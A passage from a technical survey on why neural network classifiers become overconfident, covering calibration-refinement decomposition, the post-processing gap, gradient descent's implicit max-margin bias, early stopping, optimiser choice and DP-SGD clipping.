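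For some model families, minimising the loss also ensures calibration, because relabelling a model's outputs gives another model in the same family. A decision tree, for example, sorts inputs into leaves and gives each leaf a probability. Relabelling its outputs changes only those probabilities, so the result is another tree of the same size. The tree of that size with the lowest population loss must therefore be calibrated, even if it sorts inputs crudely.

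### Calibration error and refinement error

The best relabelling also divides a predictor's loss into two parts. Write $C = \mathbb{E}[y \mid f(x)]$ for the frequency of label 1 among inputs that receive the same output. For squared loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - C)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[C(1 - C)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

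The calibration error is the loss that the best relabelling would remove, and the refinement error is what would be left. (This calibration error averages squared gaps, so it is not the same number as the ECE.)

Suppose a model gives half of the flights a 0.9 probability of being late, and 70% of those are late. It gives the other half a probability of 0.2, and 20% of those are late. The first group has a calibration error of $(0.9 - 0.7)^2 = 0.04$ and a refinement error of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The second has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The table averages over the groups and compares the model with two alternatives.

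| Predictions | Calibration error | Refinement error | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 for every flight | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.185 | 0.205 |
| 0.7 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 |

The overconfident model has a lower loss than the calibrated constant because telling the two groups apart reduces its loss by more than its calibration error adds. The same is true of logistic regression in the counterexample. Its cross-entropy of 0.424 consists of a calibration error of 0.078 and a refinement error of 0.347 (the parts are rounded), while the constant ½ has a refinement error of 0.693. This is why scikit-learn warns that a model with a lower squared loss can be worse calibrated. A predictor that is free to relabel its outputs can always remove the calibration error and still tell the groups apart, as the last row of the table shows.

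*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derived the decomposition for every strictly proper loss and any finite number of classes, extending DeGroot and Fienberg's result for two classes. With cross-entropy, the calibration error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from $C$ to the prediction, and the refinement error is the average entropy of $C$. Berta and colleagues added the relabelling interpretation, which also makes both parts easier to estimate, by fitting a relabelling on held-out data and measuring how far the loss falls.

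Berta and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10. They found that the two errors reached their minimums at different times, and they based a training procedure on this finding. The same thing may have happened in the 2017 training run in which test error fell while test cross-entropy rose. The network could have been getting better at telling classes apart while its calibration error grew faster than the other error fell.

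### The post-processing gap

A neural network computes a continuous function, so it cannot reproduce a relabelling that jumps suddenly from 0.5 to 1. Błasiok and colleagues therefore restrict relabellings to $\kappa(v) = v + \eta(v)$, where the slope of the adjustment $\eta$ never exceeds 1 and $\kappa(v)$ stays between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such a relabelling can achieve:

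$$\mathrm{pGap}(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))^2\bigr] - \inf_{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - \kappa(f(x)))^2\bigr].$$

Their main theorem ties it to the smooth calibration error, which uses the same kind of function $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

Both bounds come from expanding a square. After an adjustment $\eta$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f)^2\bigr] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f)\,\eta(f)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(f)^2\bigr].$$

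The middle term is at most twice the smooth calibration error, by definition, and the last term only adds to the loss, so no adjustment can reduce the loss by more than $2\,\mathrm{smCE}$. For the lower bound, let $\beta$ be the smooth calibration error and $\eta$ the function that attains it. Adjusting the outputs by $\beta\eta$ reduces the loss by $2\beta^2 - \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(f)^2]$, which is at least $\beta^2$ because $\eta$ stays between −1 and 1.

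Because the lower bound is squared, a small gap in loss can accompany a much larger calibration error. If a predictor gives 0.55 for a fair coin, its smooth calibration error is 0.05, but correcting the prediction to 0.5 reduces the expected squared loss by only 0.0025. An optimiser that stops within 0.01 of the best loss might leave a smooth calibration error of up to 0.1.

The same definition would fail for cross-entropy. Suppose two equally common inputs have true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and a predictor gives them probabilities ever closer to 0 and 1. Its smooth calibration error approaches only 0.05, but its cross-entropy grows without limit, and so does the reduction in loss from a relabelling. Błasiok and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the logit instead, which for two classes is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at most 4 in either direction. This gives a similar quadratic relation,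 which implies that $\mathrm{smCE}(f) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{pGap}/2}$, with the gap now measured in cross-entropy. Logits also suit neural networks, since layers added to a classifier would normally go before the softmax.

### Proofs and conjectures about deep networks

The argument that training should produce a predictor with a small post-processing gap rests on depth. A gentle relabelling of the predictions is a simple function of one number, so a deep network can compute it, at least approximately, with a few extra layers. If a deep network were badly miscalibrated, a slightly larger network would therefore have a noticeably lower loss, and one might expect thorough training to have found that improvement. The argument does not apply to logistic regression, which has no extra layers to compute the relabelling.

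Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised kind of training, which minimises the expected squared loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of complexity, such as the network's depth. They assume that the family contains every relabelled version of each of its members, and that relabelling raises the complexity by at most 1. Then the minimiser's post-processing gap is at most $\lambda$. If some relabelling lowered its loss by more than $\lambda$, the relabelled predictor would have a lower total, since the complexity term would rise by at most $\lambda$, and the original would not be the minimiser. With $\lambda = 0.0025$, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.05.

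A related theorem needs no complexity penalty. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for most values of $n$, the $n$-node network with the lowest expected loss is nearly calibrated even within groups of inputs, provided that the groups are large enough and a small network of $k$ nodes can identify them. If the network were seriously miscalibrated on such a group, adding a few nodes could correct the failure and substantially lower the loss. The lowest achievable loss never rises as networks grow and can't fall below zero, so such a large drop is possible at only a few sizes. At every other size, the network with the lowest loss can't have a serious calibration failure on these groups. For groups that a 10-node network can identify, the theorem guarantees a calibration error of at most about 0.1 at all but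 1,200 sizes. The network can still be far from the true probabilities, and the theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or the amount of data needed.

Extending the theorem to SGD is a conjecture. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that changing a deep network's weights so that it computes $\kappa(f(x))$ instead of $f(x)$ may be a simple update for SGD, which would then have made any worthwhile relabelling by the end of training. They call this idea informal and speculative. They also point to the hypothesis that SGD behaves as though it penalises complexity, in which case their theorem might apply, but nobody has specified the penalty. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the argument to language models and also presents the mechanism as a conjecture.

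Błasiok and colleagues also argue informally that if one more layer would clearly lower a leading model's test loss, the practitioners training it would have added the layer. This argument seems less convincing for image classifiers, which researchers have mostly compared by accuracy. A relabelling can lower the loss without changing the accuracy, so someone working on accuracy could easily overlook it.

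### Population loss and training loss

These theorems about calibration on new data all concern the population loss, which the optimiser has no access to. The characterisation of calibration still holds if the training set replaces the whole distribution, but it then applies only to the training examples. The predictor is calibrated on those examples if and only if no relabelling can lower the training loss.

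Minimising a proper loss on the training set may imply little about calibration on new data. Suppose a two-class network has memorised its training set and predicts with 0.99 confidence on every image, but is right on all of its training images and only 80% of new ones.

| Confidence on every image | Training cross-entropy | Cross-entropy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

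Reducing the confidence to 0.80 would calibrate the network on new images and nearly halve its loss there. But the same change would raise the training loss from 0.01 to 0.22, so an optimiser would undo it. The best relabelling for the training images instead raises the confidence from 0.99 to 1. The network may well have the capacity to make the correction needed for new images, but the training loss does not favour it.

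Błasiok and colleagues set this problem aside in their proofs but use it to explain why older image classifiers, trained on small datasets, were poorly calibrated. They argue that with very large datasets, a network close to optimal for the training loss should also be close to optimal for the population loss. Carrell and colleagues' experiment with fresh and repeated images fits this account well.

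Later work has tried to prove guarantees for finite samples. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* covers training on $n$ examples with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the size of the predictor. If the family contains all its relabelled versions, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) \le \sqrt{\lambda + \mathrm{err}} + 6\,\mathfrak{R}_n + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

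where $\mathrm{err}$ is the amount by which the optimiser misses the lowest penalised training loss, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can match random labels on $n$ inputs. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$ the last term is only 0.012. The complexity term is the obstacle for deep networks. If a family can fit any labels at all, $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is ½ and the term equals 3, but a smooth calibration error can never exceed 1, so the bound is empty for the networks that memorise their data.

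The assumption about relabelled versions is also hard to meet. Kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples, satisfy it for one common similarity measure when the input is a single number, but not when it has several dimensions. A weaker guarantee still holds in that case, but its error shrinks more slowly as the amount of data grows.

Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove a guarantee closer to ordinary practice, for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. Given enough data, enough hidden units and a suitable number of steps, both the smooth calibration error and the error rate become small. The proof assumes that the network's features can separate the two classes in the training data by a fixed distance, and it bounds the calibration error on those data by the average distance between prediction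 and label. Such a network is calibrated because it is confident and almost always right. The guarantee does not cover a network like WideResNet 32, which is often wrong on new images.

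## How gradient descent raises confidence on data the network already fits

After a network classifies a training image correctly, its cross-entropy loss on that image can still fall, because the loss reaches zero only if the network gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the weights even after the network classifies every training image correctly, and these changes raise the network's confidence.

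### The gradient on a correctly classified example

For an example with correct label $y$, the cross-entropy in terms of the logits is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the predicted probability $\hat p_k$. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others, so

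$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = \hat p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \hat p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq y.$$

As in the chicken example, a step against this gradient raises the correct logit and lowers the others. Softmax gives every class a positive probability, so $\hat p_y$ is always below 1 and the gradient is never zero, however well the network fits the example.

It does shrink quickly. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. For $K$ classes and a margin of at least zero, Morosini and colleagues derive

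$$\frac{1}{K} e^{-m} \;\le\; 1 - \hat p_y \;\le\; (K-1)\, e^{-m}.$$

Each extra unit of margin makes the gradient roughly 2.7 times smaller, but its direction stays the same.

Some losses do let the network stop. Morosini and colleagues also trained networks with squared error on the logits, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. That loss is zero at finite logits. With ten classes, softmax turns those target logits into a confidence of only 0.23, and the networks were severely underconfident. (Squared error on the probabilities is a proper loss, but squared error on the logits is not.)

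### An example with one weight

Suppose each input $x$ is +1 or −1, and its label is $x$ 90% of the time and flipped to $-x$ otherwise. A model with a single weight $w$ assigns probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$ to the label $x$. The training sample happens to contain no flipped labels, so the training loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Here it gives

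$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{w}}, \quad\text{so}\quad (1+e^w)\,dw = dt.$$

Integrating from $w = 0$ at time 0 gives

$$e^{w} + w = t + 1.$$

For large $t$ the exponential dominates, and $w$ grows like $\log t$. The model picks the label that equals $x$ as soon as $w$ is positive, so its accuracy on new data is 90% from then on. The population loss is

$$R(w) = 0.9 \log(1+e^{-w}) + 0.1 \log(1+e^{w}),$$

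which is lowest, at 0.325, when the confidence is 0.9 and $w = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$.

| Time $t$ | Weight $w$ | Confidence | Training loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.496 | 0.540 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 0.107 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.691 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.921 |

The model is underconfident at first and almost perfectly calibrated at $t = 10$. After that, the training loss keeps falling while the population loss rises. By $t = 1{,}000$, the population loss is about the same as for a model that gives both labels a probability of ½, even though the trained model is right nine times out of ten. Its expected calibration error (ECE) levels off near 0.10 because confidence can't exceed 1, but the population loss has no upper limit.

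Nothing goes wrong with the optimisation here. Every step lowers the training loss, and the sample contains no evidence that labels are ever flipped.

### Linear classifiers with many weights

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that linear classifiers with any number of weights behave in the same way. They assume that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector $w_*$ classifies every training example correctly. Moving the weights in the direction of $w_*$ raises every example's margin and lowers the loss, so the gradient can't be zero at any finite weight vector. But gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient towards zero, which is only possible if the weights grow without limit.

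They also found the direction in which the weights grow. For two classes, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$,

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction, the one whose decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Late in training, an example with margin $m$ contributes about $e^{-m}$ to the gradient, so the examples with the smallest margins dominate it and the weights turn to increase those margins. Many other directions also fit the data, and this preference among them is the implicit bias of gradient descent.

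On separable data, any method that drives cross-entropy to zero must make the weights grow without limit. The optimiser determines the direction in which they grow. In one of Soudry and colleagues' experiments, the optimiser Adam fitted every training label but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction. The overconfidence therefore comes mainly from the training loss, and the optimiser affects how quickly it develops and which inputs it affects most.

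The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction much more slowly, with an error of about $1/\log t$. If the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as $\log t$, because the model's confidence in that mistake keeps increasing. Soudry and colleagues observed the same pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

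| Epoch | Norm of last layer's weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

If nearly all the validation loss at epoch 4,000 came from the 8.9% of images the network misclassified, their average loss was about 13. That corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about two in a million.

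Soudry and colleagues recommend using validation error rather than validation loss to decide when to stop training, and write that the rising loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse". That is fair if only the chosen label matters, but for anyone who uses the probabilities, the network at epoch 4,000 is probably much worse than the one at epoch 50.

### Fitting noisy labels

The one-weight example relied on a lucky sample. If one training label in 20 had been flipped, the training loss would have had a finite minimum at $w = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$, and the confidence would have settled at 95%. But a model with enough weights can fit the flipped labels too.

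Suppose ten training photos share a feature, and nine are labelled "cat" and one "dog". In the population, 90% of photos with this feature are labelled "cat". Each photo also has a mark found in no other photo. A linear model gives the shared feature a weight $a$ and the mark on photo $i$ a weight $b_i$, so the score for "cat" on photo $i$ is $a + b_i$. The model fits all ten labels if $a = 1$, $b_i = -2$ for the "dog" photo, and $b_i = 0$ for the other nine.

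Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies that the weight on the shared feature, $a$, grows like $0.73 \log t$, because the maximum-margin solution has $a = 8/11$. A new photo has a mark that the model never trained on, and the weight on that mark is still zero if training started from zero. The photo's score for "cat" is therefore $a$, so the model's confidence in "cat" approaches 100%, even though only 90% of such photos have that label. Fitting the "dog" label slows the growth of $a$ but doesn't stop it. In a numerical solution of the gradient-flow equations, starting from zero, the model's confidence on new photos reaches the correct 90% shortly after the model has fitted the "dog" label, and the model is overconfident from then on.

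Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, give the general argument in a few lines. Put the $n$ training inputs into the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels, each +1 or −1, into a vector $y$. If the rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples, then

$$w = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y$$

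gives $Xw = y$. Every training score equals its label, so the data are linearly separable whatever the labels are, and even random labels would do. Noise in the labels then no longer gives the training loss a finite minimum. (Models that can't fit all their labels can be overconfident too, but for a different reason.)

### Deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to many deep networks. A network with weights $\theta$ is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its outputs by $c^L$:

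$$\Phi(c\,\theta; x) = c^L\, \Phi(\theta; x).$$

Ordinary convolutional and fully connected networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added at each layer). Their order is the number of layers. Increasing every weight in a ten-layer network of this kind by 7% doubles all its logits, since $1.07^{10} \approx 2$. This raises the network's confidence without changing its answers.

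Lyu and Li assume that the training loss, summed over the examples, eventually falls below a small threshold. With two classes the threshold is $\ln 2$, the smallest loss a misclassified example can have, so by then the network classifies every training example correctly. After that, the training loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. Their norm grows only like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, but the outputs scale with the $L$th power of the norm, so the margins grow like $\log t$, as in a linear model.

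The direction of the weights also keeps improving, as measured by the normalised margin. This is the smallest training margin divided by $\|\theta\|^L$, which removes the effect of making the weights larger. Lyu and Li proved that a smoothed version of it never decreases once the loss is below the threshold. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin, but in a deep network it may not give the largest possible margin.

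For networks with ReLU units, the proof covers gradient flow but not gradient descent with finite steps, and it excludes bias terms. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, the normalised margin also rose in networks with bias terms. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) later proved similar results for networks that are only approximately homogeneous, including some with residual connections, under a stronger separability condition.

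These theorems describe the limit of very long training, and a typical training run stops far short of it. Lyu and Li found that, with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 epochs. But a network can become overconfident before the direction of its weights converges. In the one-weight example, the direction is right from the start, and the confidence is already 99% at $t = 100$.

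Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, studied this in a training run of ordinary length. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth after epoch 150. Test loss and test ECE both rose after the cut. The loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the rise in test loss came entirely from the misclassified ones. The network became more confident in both its right and wrong answers, as one would expect if its logits were growing on all images.

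Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the optimiser raises confidence on the training images by enlarging the weights. This would help explain why weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved calibration in the 2017 experiments.

### Stopping early

In the one-weight example the model is almost perfectly calibrated if training stops at $t = 10$. Wu and colleagues prove a much more general version for logistic regression. They make these assumptions:

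- The inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose total variance is finite.
- The true probability of each label has the logistic form that the model assumes, with true weights $w^*$.
- The labels contain a constant amount of noise, so no classifier can be perfect.
- The rank of $\Sigma$ is at least the number of training examples, so the model can fit every training label.

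This definition of calibration is stricter than the usual one. It measures calibration error as the average squared difference between each input's predicted and true probabilities, so a model that always predicts the average label would not count as calibrated.

Under these assumptions, gradient descent that stops at the right time has a population loss that approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows. The calibration error is at most half of the excess loss, so it goes to zero too. For a suitable stopping time, the excess loss is, up to constants, at most

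$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1, \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\,\|w^*_{0:k}\|^2\}\,\ln^2(n/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \|w^*_{k:\infty}\|_\Sigma^2$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $w^*_{0:k}$ contains the $k$ components of the true weights that matter most for the predictions, and $w^*_{k:\infty}$ contains the rest. More data shrinks the first term, while a larger $k$ shrinks the second but can increase the first. Letting $k$ grow slowly enough with $n$ sends both to zero.

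The proof works because gradient descent starting from zero can't move the weights far before it reaches a low training loss. Until the training loss falls to that of any chosen weight vector $u$, the weights are never further from $u$ than $u$ is from zero, so their norm is at most $2\|u\|$. This limits how extreme the logits can become.

If training continues indefinitely, the weights grow in a fixed direction and the predicted probability goes to 0 or 1 for almost every input. The population loss goes to infinity, and the calibration error never falls below a positive constant. An input with a true probability of 0.7 then contributes at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the calibration error. More data doesn't help as long as the model still has enough weights to fit every label.

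The theorem's stopping time depends on the true weights, because training has to stop when the training loss reaches that of $w^*_{0:k}$. Wu and colleagues say that this is not a practical algorithm and treat the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time. In practice, one would use a validation set to choose the stopping time.

They also prove that fitting every training label can reduce accuracy. For one class of problems, every classifier that does so has an excess error rate of at least about $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving that bound requires raising the sample size to its fourth power, such as from a thousand examples to a trillion. In Soudry and colleagues' run on CIFAR-10, by contrast, validation error kept falling after the network had fitted its labels. CIFAR-10 probably has much less label noise than these problems, so fitting every label may reduce accuracy less.

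Early stopping has much the same effect as a penalty on large weights. Wu and colleagues compare the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ to the weights that minimise the training loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. For any smooth convex loss, the angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the norm of the gradient descent vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the penalised one. Training for longer therefore resembles training with a weaker penalty.

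Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, had already proved a similar guarantee for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It applies to any distribution of two-class data with bounded inputs, however noisy the labels. With early stopping, the network's probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data, the width and the training time grow together. The proof requires unrealistically wide networks. Reducing the excess loss to the order of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^8$ hidden units, or a hundred million for $\epsilon = 0.1$, even if one knows how far to let the weights move.

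Ji and colleagues showed that, when the input is a single number, a rule that fits every noisy label and doesn't behave too wildly between training points can't reach the best possible test error. They did not prove that early stopping is necessary, because their result leaves open whether high-dimensional networks could fit their labels and still do well.

Stopping training when the network is best calibrated may leave it less accurate. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the epoch with the lowest validation ECE, a network trained with cross-entropy was better calibrated on the test set but made significantly more errors. Berta and colleagues point out that once the training set is well separated, the network has to be very confident to remain calibrated on it. They suggest choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error on validation data and correcting the confidence afterwards. *Do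 Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) instead proposes continuing to train, using a frozen copy of the network from an early epoch as a reference to limit later overconfidence.

### Curvature and the choice of optimiser

Morosini and colleagues asked whether calibration during training is related to the shape of the loss around the current weights. They trained their small CIFAR-10 network with five optimisers at four learning rates each, and tracked ECE and sharpness throughout. Sharpness is an estimate of how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction.

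| Optimiser | Correlation of sharpness with training ECE | Correlation of sharpness with test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |

AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay, and SAM is designed to find flat regions of the loss. Muon rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally.

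Margins explain part of the correlation on the training set. Once the network has classified every training example correctly, each bin has an accuracy of 100%, so the training ECE is just the average of $1 - \hat p_y$. The inequality for a single example then gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\,Q \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; (K-1)\,Q, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-m_i}.$$

The sharpness is also at most a constant times $Q$, as long as the logits don't respond too strongly to changes in the weights. Growing margins therefore push both ECE and sharpness towards zero. Before the network has fitted all its labels, the theory provides only upper bounds, which don't force ECE and sharpness to move together, so their strong correlation in that phase is an empirical finding.

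The upper bound on ECE also holds for test data, but it is not very informative there. A misclassified image has a negative margin, so its term in $Q$ is greater than 1 and grows as the network becomes more confident in the mistake. With ten classes, one test image in 1,300 with a margin of −5 is enough to push the bound above 1, which is the largest value ECE can take.

Morosini and colleagues attribute Muon's near-zero training ECE and high test ECE to its unusually large training margins. The rescaling is a likely reason for those margins. Ordinary gradient descent slows down as the gradient shrinks, so the weight in the one-weight example grows only like $\log t$. With steps of fixed size, the weight would grow in proportion to $t$, and the population loss at $t = 100$ would be 10 instead of 0.47. In a related result, Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, and the training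 loss on handwritten digits dropped below $10^{-800}$.

The Muon optimiser may also favour a different direction. On linearly separable data, an idealised version maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm rather than the ordinary Euclidean norm. The spectral norm is the most that a weight matrix can stretch a vector of unit length. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines when Muon loses this spectral-norm bias.

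The optimisers differed less in a deeper network. When Morosini and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy, all four optimisers they tried gave a training ECE below 1%. Muon's test ECE was 6.5%, lower than SGD's 8.1%. Muon is therefore an especially clear example of a general problem, but it does not always give the worst calibration.

To reduce overconfidence on new images, they propose a loss called CalMO, which adds two penalties to cross-entropy:

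$$L_{\text{CalMO}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\log \hat p_y(x) + \lambda_r\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\hat p(x)\,\|\,\hat p(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr) + \lambda_s\, \|\nabla_x m(x,y)\|^2\Bigr].$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is a copy of the image with a small change chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. The first penalty applies when the predictions for the image and $x_{\text{adv}}$ differ, and the second applies when the margin changes quickly with the input. The idea is that a large margin on a training image is useful only if it also holds for similar images, because new images may resemble training images without matching them.

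| Optimiser | Test ECE, cross-entropy | Test ECE, CalMO | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 8.1% | 5.6% | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| AdamW | 6.1% | 4.5% | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| Muon | 6.5% | 1.9% | 80.3% | 81.7% |
| SAM | 2.0% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

Muon improved the most, as the fragile-margin explanation predicts, but it needed both penalties. The change for SAM is smaller than the variation between runs. With SGD, some of the improvement in ECE may reflect the higher accuracy. CalMO also raised the training ECE slightly in every case, for example from 0.3% to 0.8% with Muon, so the networks became better calibrated on new images while fitting their training labels a little less confidently. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already fits well, had a lower test ECE than CalMO with both SGD and AdamW.

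## Whether gradient descent penalises some learned patterns too little

A possible explanation for overconfidence is that gradient descent penalises some of the patterns a network learns too little. A network might learn that a green background means "frog", for instance, and give that rule more weight than it deserves. The hypothesis can mean three different things:

1. The loss is lenient towards confident errors, so a network loses little by making them.
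2. The training sample has too few cases in which the pattern fails, so patterns that fit noise go unpenalised.
3. The optimiser prefers such patterns to others that would give the same training loss.

Each would need a different remedy: a stricter loss, more data or another optimiser.

### Penalties for confident errors

Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily. In a two-class problem, the loss at a confidence of 0.99 is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one. Raising the confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the loss by about 0.095 nats when the answer is right and increases it by 2.3 when it is wrong. This change therefore lowers the average loss only if more than 96% of the answers are right.

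The gradients also penalise overconfidence heavily. At a confidence of 0.99, a wrong answer changes the logit 99 times as much as a right one, in the opposite direction. These changes cancel when one answer in a hundred is wrong, which is when the network is calibrated at that confidence.

Moderate overconfidence incurs a smaller penalty. If a two-class network is right 72% of the time, assigning 87% confidence to every prediction raises its average loss by only 0.08 nats compared with assigning 72%. The population loss is still lower at 72%, so gradient descent on that loss would correct the error, though slowly.

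Carrell and colleagues found that networks were usually well calibrated on their training images. If the loss penalised confident errors too little, the networks would make them on those images too.

Confident errors carry too little weight in DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent that limits what a trained model can reveal about any single training example. It clips each example's gradient, shortening it to a set threshold if it is longer, and then adds random noise to the update. Confident errors produce long gradients, so clipping reduces their influence most.

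Suppose 80% of a group of identical inputs have label 1, the rest have label 0, and training clips each input's gradient with respect to the logit to a magnitude of at most 0.1. Without clipping, the gradients from the two labels balance when the model's confidence in label 1, $p$, is 0.80. With clipping, each label-0 input contributes at most 0.1, so the balance becomes $0.8(1-p) = 0.2 \times 0.1$ and the confidence settles at 0.975.

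*A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of overconfidence on image and text tasks. On Food101, a food-photo dataset, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.4% with DP-SGD and 3.5% with ordinary training. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the ECE was 9.0% with DP-SGD and 7.9% with ordinary training.

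The private models were also less accurate, by almost seven points on Food101. However, DP-SGD pushed confidence towards 0 and 1 even in a logistic regression with two inputs, where accuracy barely changed and the model had too few weights to memorise its data. Zhang and colleagues name clipping as a major cause. A different clipping rule lowered the ECE on the image tasks but made almost no difference on the text tasks, so the details are less certain. Ordinary SGD does not clip each example's gradient, so clipping can't explain the overconfidence of WideResNet 32.

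### Overconfidence at the exact minimum

The one-weight example in the previous section relied on a lucky sample with no flipped labels. Bai and colleagues proved that ordinary samples also produce overconfidence, even when there are far more examples than weights. They studied logistic regression with $d$ independent, normally distributed inputs, where the true probability of label 1 is $\sigma(w_*^\top x)$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The model has the same form, so with unlimited data it would recover the true weights $w_*$ and be perfectly calibrated.

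With $n$ examples, the model has the weights $\hat w$ that minimise the training loss exactly. This loss is convex and has a single minimum, so every optimiser that reaches it returns the same weights. Any overconfidence must therefore come from the sample.

The theorem applies in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow together and $d/n$ approaches a small constant. At every stated confidence $p$ between 0.5 and 1, the model is overconfident by about $C_p\, d/n$, where $C_p$ is positive. Doubling the data roughly halves this gap, but the model remains overconfident.

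Label noise in a finite sample correlates slightly with inputs that have nothing to do with the label. Using these correlations lowers the training loss, so the model that exactly minimises that loss uses them. On new data they only add noise to the logit.

Bai and colleagues also give the true accuracy at a stated confidence $p$ in closed form:

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_*\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta \;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_*\|\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

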